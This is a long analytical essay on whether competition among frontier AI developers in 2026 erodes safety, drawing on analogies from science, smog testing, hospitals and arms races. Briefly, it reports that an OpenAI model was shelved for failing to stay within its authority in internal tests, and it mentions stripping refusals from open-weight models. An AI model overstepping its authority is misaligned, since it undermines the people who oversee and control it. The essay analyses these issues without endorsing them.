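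Besides pausing, OpenAI made lasting changes. It disconnected its training environments for frontier models from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs, according to Constantin. If this overhead applied to an entire project that would otherwise take ten weeks, the project would take twelve weeks on the same chips. This is a rare published estimate of how much computing a precaution requires, and it supports the assumption of a trade-off between speed and safety.

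OpenAI now asks for a "safety case", a structured argument that a model behaves as intended, with evidence from throughout training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI believes such measures slow releases but give it more confidence in proceeding safely.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is the clearest case of a company acting before any harm to the public. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, discusses the decision along with the training pauses. However, two incidents within three months had probably made OpenAI more cautious, and another after a public release would have been very damaging. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have made the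 same decision in the spring.

Shelving the release also hurt OpenAI's business less than it would have if each company sold only one product. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra in September, and two days after the second incident it launched cheaper models that it had already trained. A developer can therefore stop training future models and still compete for customers with its current ones, but it loses business later, when its next generation arrives behind schedule.

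There is less evidence about Meta. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns when he spoke of the Muse delay in September, and implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown. If a company can decide by itself to hold back an unsafe model, as he suggested, then competition does not always push companies to release one. But a company can also call a delay a safety measure when the product isn't ready. Results from the tests that led to the delay would make his account more convincing.

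Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the strongest contrary case, because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it. The company moved the start of the main training phase from November to January and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It intends to use the time to make the model harder to steal and to align it better with human values. Mathur reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

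No incident was the immediate cause of the delay, but Anthropic had disclosed its own breaches in July, several safety researchers had broken with the company, and rumours were spreading of a breakthrough that could defeat encryption. The delay may have prevented harm, but nobody can observe what would have happened if training had begun in November.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a six-week lag might reduce a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. With the assumed decisiveness of 0.075 a month, the lag multiplies each rival's odds against the delayed developer by about 1.11. In a race between three evenly matched developers, the delayed developer's chance would fall from 33.3 to about 31.1 percent, while an 11-day lag would reduce it only to about 32.7 percent. These losses are small because Gan assumes that short leads are not very decisive, and they would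 be larger if leads mattered more.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after it announced the delay, which suggests that shareholders do not always punish caution. They may have thought that the delay reduced the risk of a costly accident, or that a stronger push for regulation would help Anthropic more than its rivals. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares were volatile for other reasons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later about $1.3 trillion.

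Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In a public exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, he listed examples that included delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering questions about biology. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's enormous computing contracts and its abandoned promise to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a review of the exchange, the blogger thezvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

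The same blogger raises a further objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi). Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to raise standards elsewhere, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In that case, a company can be more careful than its rivals and still make the industry less safe, if its progress pushes them to hurry. The release record cannot settle this, because it shows when each company paused but not how fast its rivals would have moved if that company had never led.

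Anthropic's written rules probably did not require the November delay. Its February 2026 commitments, which dropped an earlier promise to delay, require it to wait only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably safe. Neither condition was likely to hold because the leading companies were so close together. A company's readiness to delay evidently depends on recent incidents, public criticism and its leaders' judgment as well as its safety framework, and any of these could change before the next model is ready.

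## What older races in other fields show

Nobody can observe how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic would work without rivals. Researchers can come closer to measuring how rivalry affects care in structural biology, where some scientists race to publish and others solve the same kind of problem with little reason to race.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the runner-up. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They used four measures:

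| Measure | How they obtained it |
|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted nearly the same structure when the archive released the first team's |
| Potential | How often other papers would probably cite the work, predicted from facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from |
| Speed | Time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure |
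| Quality | An index of three technical scores, such as how much detail the X-ray data show |

The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

About a fifth of the structures came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published 19 percent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less to gain from being first. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's regressions, shows how each group's work differed between proteins of low potential (the 10th percentile) and high potential (the 90th).

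| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

In ordinary laboratories, scientists were also more likely to race to solve high-potential proteins (about 10 percent) than low-potential ones (6 percent). If quality dropped only because important proteins were harder to solve, it should have dropped equally in ordinary laboratories and genomics groups. It did drop somewhat in the genomics groups, either because important proteins were harder in ways the data did not show or because these scientists also cared a little about being first. Hill and Stein therefore treat 0.4 standard deviations as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

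Other evidence supports this explanation. Individual lead scientists tended to produce lower-quality work on their high-potential projects than on their other projects. In a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran in several fields, scientists who believed a project was highly competitive chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

The direct link between races and quality is much weaker. Structures that were actually in a race scored only 0.018 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, while the archive records only the rivals that actually emerged. Their argument is plausible, but it means their conclusion depends mainly on the comparison between the two groups.

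Speed alone is also a poor sign of carelessness. The genomics groups took 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary laboratories, but the genomics groups' structures were no worse. They saved time mainly by not writing papers. Comparisons of how long AI developers spend on testing have the same weakness if they don't show how the developers used the time.

The reward for winning a scientific race is fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations. If another month of work carried a 10 percent risk of losing, it would lower a scientist's expected citations by about 2 percent, so she would continue only if the month improved the paper by more than that. AI developers may have much more to lose by coming second, which would give them a stronger reason to rush.

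The harm from a poor protein structure is less comparable to the harm AI could cause. Later teams usually improve on a poor structure, though they often need a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A poor structure wastes other scientists' money but doesn't endanger the public, while a catastrophe caused by AI might be impossible to repair.

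### Lenient smog tests and safer hospitals

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer who would have spent thousands of dollars a year on repairs and servicing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

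Better cars in competitive areas are unlikely to explain the apparent leniency, because competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Mechanics measured the exhaust of cars built before 1996 and could make temporary adjustments or even test a different car, while newer cars had a computer that recorded faults. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition, and garages with loyal customers responded less to competition.

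The effect in New York was very small. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) estimate it at less than 0.1 percentage points for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, compared with an overall pass rate of 93 percent. They think the garages already had so many rivals that one more made little difference.

Their own study covers Chile, where many towns had only one or two testing companies until the government let in another. They used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor entered, the share of cars passing the smog test at existing companies rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so these companies failed about half as many cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20 percent. The largest change came when a monopoly ended, and additional competitors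 had little further effect.

If AI followed the same pattern, a merger that reduced five developers to four would do little for safety. Only a monopoly would remove the problem, and an unregulated monopoly could raise prices. The Chilean government avoids this by setting the price of testing through public tenders, but no government sets the price of AI models.

English hospitals provide evidence that competition can improve safety. In 2006 the government began letting patients choose between hospitals and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients could reach many hospitals with areas where they could reach few, before and after the reform. A market that was 10 percent less concentrated had about 3 percent fewer deaths after heart attacks, and costs did not rise.

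Critics objected that heart attack patients do not choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them there. Supporters of the study replied that the death rate reflects how well the whole hospital is run. A hospital that improves its management to attract patients for planned operations may also treat emergencies better.

Competition seems to have had the opposite effect in England in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that paid for treatment. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times were shorter but death rates after heart attacks were higher. The buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times but knew little about death rates.

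### Which kinds of quality competition improves

Competition improves the qualities that buyers can see and value, and it can erode those whose cost falls on others. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a precaution costs a company c per customer and prevents harm worth b to the customer, who takes a share s of that benefit into account when choosing what to buy. It also prevents harm worth h to other people, of which the company would otherwise expect to pay a share l in damages or fines. The precaution pays for itself when

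s × b + l × h > c,

but it benefits society whenever b + h > c.

Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 and saves the customer $30. If customers take half of that saving into account, the precaution is worth $15 to the company, and a company that leaves it out will lose customers to one that doesn't. Now suppose another $10 precaution saves the customer only $2 but saves other people $100. If customers again count half of their saving and the company expects to pay 5 percent of the harm to others, the precaution is worth only $6 to the company. A monopolist could afford it out of its profits, though it might choose not to, but a company with close rivals may have to drop it to keep its prices competitive.

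In the smog tests, b is negative for the owner of a car that should fail, because an honest result means a repair bill and most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people. For hospital death rates in the 1990s, s was close to zero. After 2006 hospitals could no longer attract patients with lower prices, so they had more reason to compete on care. Structural biologists can see the quality of each other's work, but they give extra credit for being first and leave later teams to pay for improvements.

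Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study with a similar result. In the study's models, stronger competition between carmakers was associated with more cheating on emissions, which buyers cannot see when they choose a car. Volkswagen's cars contained devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran during them.

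In the Chilean study, companies became more lenient about brakes and other safety faults as well as exhaust, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers still learned about the faults and protected themselves by repairing them or driving more carefully. But accidents have many causes, so inspections may have too little influence on them to show up in the data.

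### Ordinary accidents and rare catastrophes in AI

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes AI accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Many everyday failures hurt customers. For example, chatbots sometimes make up facts, which discourages banks and other cautious customers from relying on them. A developer that solved this problem would win business, so competition should make AI models more reliable.

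Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. Customers cannot tell which of two developers has reduced a very small risk by more, and most of the victims would not be customers. Trout adds that young, unprofitable companies have more reason to fear falling behind this year than to fear a lawsuit that may never come.

More competitors can also make this kind of safety research more expensive per customer. Like training, this research costs the same however many customers a developer has. If each developer runs its own programme, it spreads that cost over fewer customers, which raises c in the formula. Developers could avoid this by sharing the research, but then each would have a reason to let the others pay for it.

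Liability can make a company take harm to others into account, but only up to what the company is worth. If a company worth $1.3 trillion caused $13 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of that, even if a court held it fully responsible.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer people said it should have a "much" higher priority when the survey's examples of such research also covered everyday harms such as biased decisions. The survey is weak evidence of neglect because it records opinions about spending, not actual spending. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and recommends making insurance against catastrophes compulsory.

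A shared reputation could give AI developers a stronger reason to prevent disasters. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American plant operators realised that one company's mistake could ruin the whole industry. They set up an institute that inspects members' plants, and its findings now affect members' insurance premiums. Trout considers this system unusually effective, partly because the government can take away an operator's licence. But the operators created it only after an accident had frightened the public, and if AI developers also wait for an accident before acting, it might be a much worse one.

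The hospitals and garages in the hospital and smog studies differ from AI developers in other ways. Bad hospital care mostly harms the hospital's own patients, and each car a lenient garage passes adds a small, measurable amount of pollution. Nobody can use past records to estimate how competition affects the risk of a type of catastrophe that has never happened. AI developers also compete on price, so the English hospitals of the 1990s are a closer comparison than those after 2006.

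### The missile gap

The missile gap, the false American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, shows how a mistake about a rival's progress can intensify a race. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The following month the president still asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles at sea. In a speech that year, McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also said the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental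 missiles on land, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

The mistaken belief was probably only one cause. The armed forces wanted even more missiles, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to expand, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's build-up also continued after the gap was disproved, which suggests that better information may come too late once a government has committed to a programme.

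AI developers can test a rival's models as soon as they go on sale, so a mistake about those models should not last for years. Unreleased models are easier to misjudge. For example, rumours about Anthropic led OpenAI to start its mathematics project. Satellite photographs of launch sites eventually settled the question of Soviet missiles, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable the model inside is. Missiles also earned no revenue, whereas AI developers have a commercial reason to build better models even if they stop fearing each other.

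### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had faded

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale bomb programme. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

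The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and is usually described as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. He later wrote that colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, to help end the war with Japan or, in some cases, to protect their careers. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than after the German surrender. They tested the first bomb ten weeks after the surrender.

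Fear of a rival can therefore start a project that continues for other reasons. An AI developer whose competitors dropped out would still have investors, customers and curious researchers. But the United States was still at war with Japan after Germany surrendered, so the Manhattan Project never lost its military purpose, and its pace in 1945 doesn't show what the scientists would have done in peacetime.

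The Manhattan Project's safety record is mixed. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them it would not. Evidently, people in a race can take time to examine a catastrophe that would also kill them. Two scientists at Los Alamos died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core, in August 1945 and May 1946. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so people can be dangerously careless even without a race.

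The physicists could estimate the risk to the atmosphere from known laws. AI developers have no comparable calculation for a system more capable than any they have built, so they depend more on tests, which take time and may miss the danger.

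## What experts, employees and critics say

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

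### How experts rated the race

The researchers invited people they knew of from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let others volunteer. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited directly or through a colleague, 163 took part. Only nine members of the whole panel said they worked for a frontier AI company.

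Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of them rated competitive dynamics. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The table shows four of the five risks with the highest average severity.

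| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

In the experts' estimates, practical precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 60 percent, and from each of the other three risks by roughly 40 percent. The experts may therefore consider racing easier to control than the concentration of power, the listed risk closest to the claim about market power and prices. But the survey described the precautions only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

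The survey defined competitive dynamics as racing by developers or states that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so it assumed the link between racing and poor safety instead of testing it. The 16.6 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much danger competition between companies adds. The survey also counted both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, although the financial loss is a much smaller disaster.

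The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. Their average estimate for competitive dynamics has a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 22 percent. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. People who study racing may worry about it more than their colleagues do, or the panel may have seen it as a cause of other harms on the list.

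The panel agreed more about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, the median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a similar rating. The developers' ratings met the study's definition of consensus for most risks, with at least 90 percent of experts within one point of the median and most choosing the median itself. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable but gave them little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together, because competition also tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules.

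People who agree to take part in a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The panel's opinion is also not fully independent of the research described so far, because the study's co-authors, many of whom were panellists, include The Anh Han, who worked on the race experiments, and Cristian Trout, who wrote about insurance against AI catastrophes.

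### The employees' open letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

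The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count from the first evening, reprinted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatures with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn:

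| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The share for Google is probably too high, because it was calculated from only about 10,000 employees and some signatories worked in other parts of the company. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, lists another 62 signatories who worked at Meta. thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent.

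The letter did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories. He said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, but did not want a pause.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, criticised the letter for playing down the danger of human extinction. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was mild but thought a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants governments to prepare for a slowdown, but only weak evidence that they think their own employer is careless.

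Some of the signatories' public comments go further. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, had the impression that competition forced all AI companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that safety gets brief attention after something goes wrong, and then everyone returns to the race. These comments support the claim that racing harms safety, but they include no example of a company skipping a test or weakening a safeguard.

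Other signatories had reservations about slowing down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors continued. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, so he wanted to plan it in advance.

### Resignations and what insiders know

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September was the most widely noticed resignation of 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts about leaving.

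Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had grasped it, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called for agreements between the leading American companies to limit their pace.

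Jacob Coxon's evidence about Anthropic's past decisions is weaker than his posts might suggest. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at the company for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure increased. His testimony is therefore a prediction by someone who knew the staff and their reasoning. Anthropic has said it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

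Coxon left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's technology. He also said that senior researchers and executives expressed more fear in private than in public. If he is right, at least some of the warnings are sincere. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, which reported his remark, called his departure the latest in a string of resignations by safety-focused researchers.

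Disagreement also continues among employees who stay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, has since given talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills that people inside the companies constantly discussed whether they should stop and whether they were "the good guys".

Employees can see unreleased models, failed tests and arguments before a launch, and they notice changes in how people work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that models do more of the work every month and have significantly sped up the company's progress. Outsiders can learn about such changes only from the company or its staff.

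Employees may be unable to publish the details that would make their testimony convincing. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Secrecy about technology can also hide evidence about safety, which may be one reason so much public testimony describes pressure in general terms.

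About 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter by the first evening, but more may have agreed with it. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or not heard of it. The first day's signatories included 267 who stayed anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in speaking openly.

Differences between companies in the share of employees who signed the letter are also hard to interpret. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety and probably attracts people who were already worried about AI. Its chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, which made signing easier for employees. Its high share of signatories is therefore not a sign that its safety work is worse than its rivals'.

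### The dispute over the word "race"

Supporters of racing argue that rivals are close behind and will continue whatever one developer or country does. If a careful competitor slows down, they say, a less careful one takes the lead and the danger remains. The argument is strongest when the rival is an authoritarian state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI first.

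Critics reply that talk of a race can help start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that the rhetoric could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. A government that hears its rival promise to win has more reason to expect the rival to hurry, and so more reason to hurry itself. In 2024, for example, a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A Chinese official could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the United States was about to race.

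Public statements may matter more in AI than they did in the missile race because governments have less other evidence to rely on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

Both sides of the debate can agree that racing is sensible against a rival who is certain to race. They disagree about whether one's own restraint makes the rival less likely to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race, and a player who is careful alone gets 0. Suppose that if one player races, the other certainly will too, so racing is worth 2. If the rival still races with probability p when the player is careful, being careful is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 2 if p is below one third.

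With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's lower payoff of 1 for mutual racing, being careful is better as long as the probability that the rival races is below two thirds. But if the rival will race regardless, racing is better with either set of payoffs. The thresholds are only illustrative.

For China, p may be well below 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, concludes that the country does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company ByteDance had set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI. But one company's team is weak evidence of a government's plans, and China could start racing later.

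The case for racing is stronger among American companies, because each can see that its rivals are training new models as fast as they can. Companies would also still have a commercial reason to compete if everyone stopped using the word "race". Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI spending will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years, and developers must outpace competitors to profit on their share.

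Even so, companies may misjudge how willing their rivals are to slow down. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the letter that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies see that the others also want to slow down. Knowing this could be enough to end the race if it is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

Critics also think the benefits of winning are overstated. They doubt that a lead would last, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the country that starts a race may not win it and that the winner could lose control of what it has built. Supporters of racing can answer that coming second to a hostile state would be worse than a small risk of losing control, but that answer depends on the risk being small, and racing may increase it.

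Talk of a race can also weaken safety by influencing legislation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI argued against some rules, including limits on the use of copyrighted material, by saying that such rules would harm America's chances against China. The argument might be correct, but a company that wants fewer rules has an obvious reason to make it.

### Whether safety warnings protect the leaders

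Other critics distrust the industry's warnings about AI as much as its boasts. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely believe their warnings. But he thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection against cheaper rivals, and that governments should not let them form "a safety cartel".

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for pacing just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business.

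In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also did not sign an industry letter defending open models that month. It replied, according to Willison, that it had never advocated banning open models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Such a crackdown could slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

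Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that people can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and then publish the altered version. The developer cannot take it back. This danger exists whether or not American companies benefit from warning about it.

The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of whom it protects than its supporters' motives are. A limit on only the most capable models would slow the leaders first and give others time to catch up. A limit on everyone's progress would preserve the leaders' advantage, and a ban on cheap open models would remove one of the main restraints on the leaders' prices. "Pacing the Frontier" did not specify a rule, so readers cannot tell from its text whether the result would favour the signatories' employers.

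Von Thun proposes that public authorities set the standards. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. He also wants competition rules that stop companies from locking customers into their products.

### Those who reject a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Donald Trump both oppose a general slowdown. In an August 2026 essay quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Zuckerberg supported "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He partly shares the reasoning of those who support racing, and he has also cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as a sign that companies can be careful without a joint slowdown. Some of his senior staff disagree, including the Meta chief scientist who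 signed the employees' letter.

Trump wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. According to Mills, Trump and others who expect AI to be safe also argue that companies face civil or criminal liability if their products are unsafe, although a company's worth limits how much it can pay.

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown but has held back individual models. According to Nolan, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

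Altman, long a supporter of faster development, moved closer to the letter's position after the attack on Hugging Face. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

If AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay would mean more deaths and lower incomes. This is the best reason to reject a slowdown, and it does not depend on China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it among the arguments for speed, but it applies only to AI that does what people intend. If another year of work made a permanent catastrophe even slightly less likely, the delay could be worthwhile, because a world that avoids the catastrophe still gets the benefits a year later. But people who die during that year would miss them,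 so the choice also depends on how much weight one gives to people alive today.

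## Attempts to slow the race and their side effects

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, so most plans for slowing the race try to change what the rivals do or what they can win. In 2026 the main attempts relied on outside inspection, joint promises and law. An older proposal, the windfall clause, would make winning less valuable.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress but not a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his plan. The first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to every frontier developer. They would report incidents, examine how each company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety practices. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by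 the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need specified safety certificates before its developer could improve it further. Developers could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend this coordination to authoritarian countries and require international inspections.

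Only the second and third steps limit speed. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a developer is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't change the reward for being first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is easier to sustain when developers learn about a rival's unreleased models earlier.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing the model, but it may do little to slow the race, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

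Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but thezvi concludes that it is less than employees have, because protecting trade secrets makes fuller access expensive and inconvenient. Both companies have also sought control over what evaluators publish.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from the company it inspects has a reason not to offend it, like the garages that passed dirty cars to keep their customers. The article also reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

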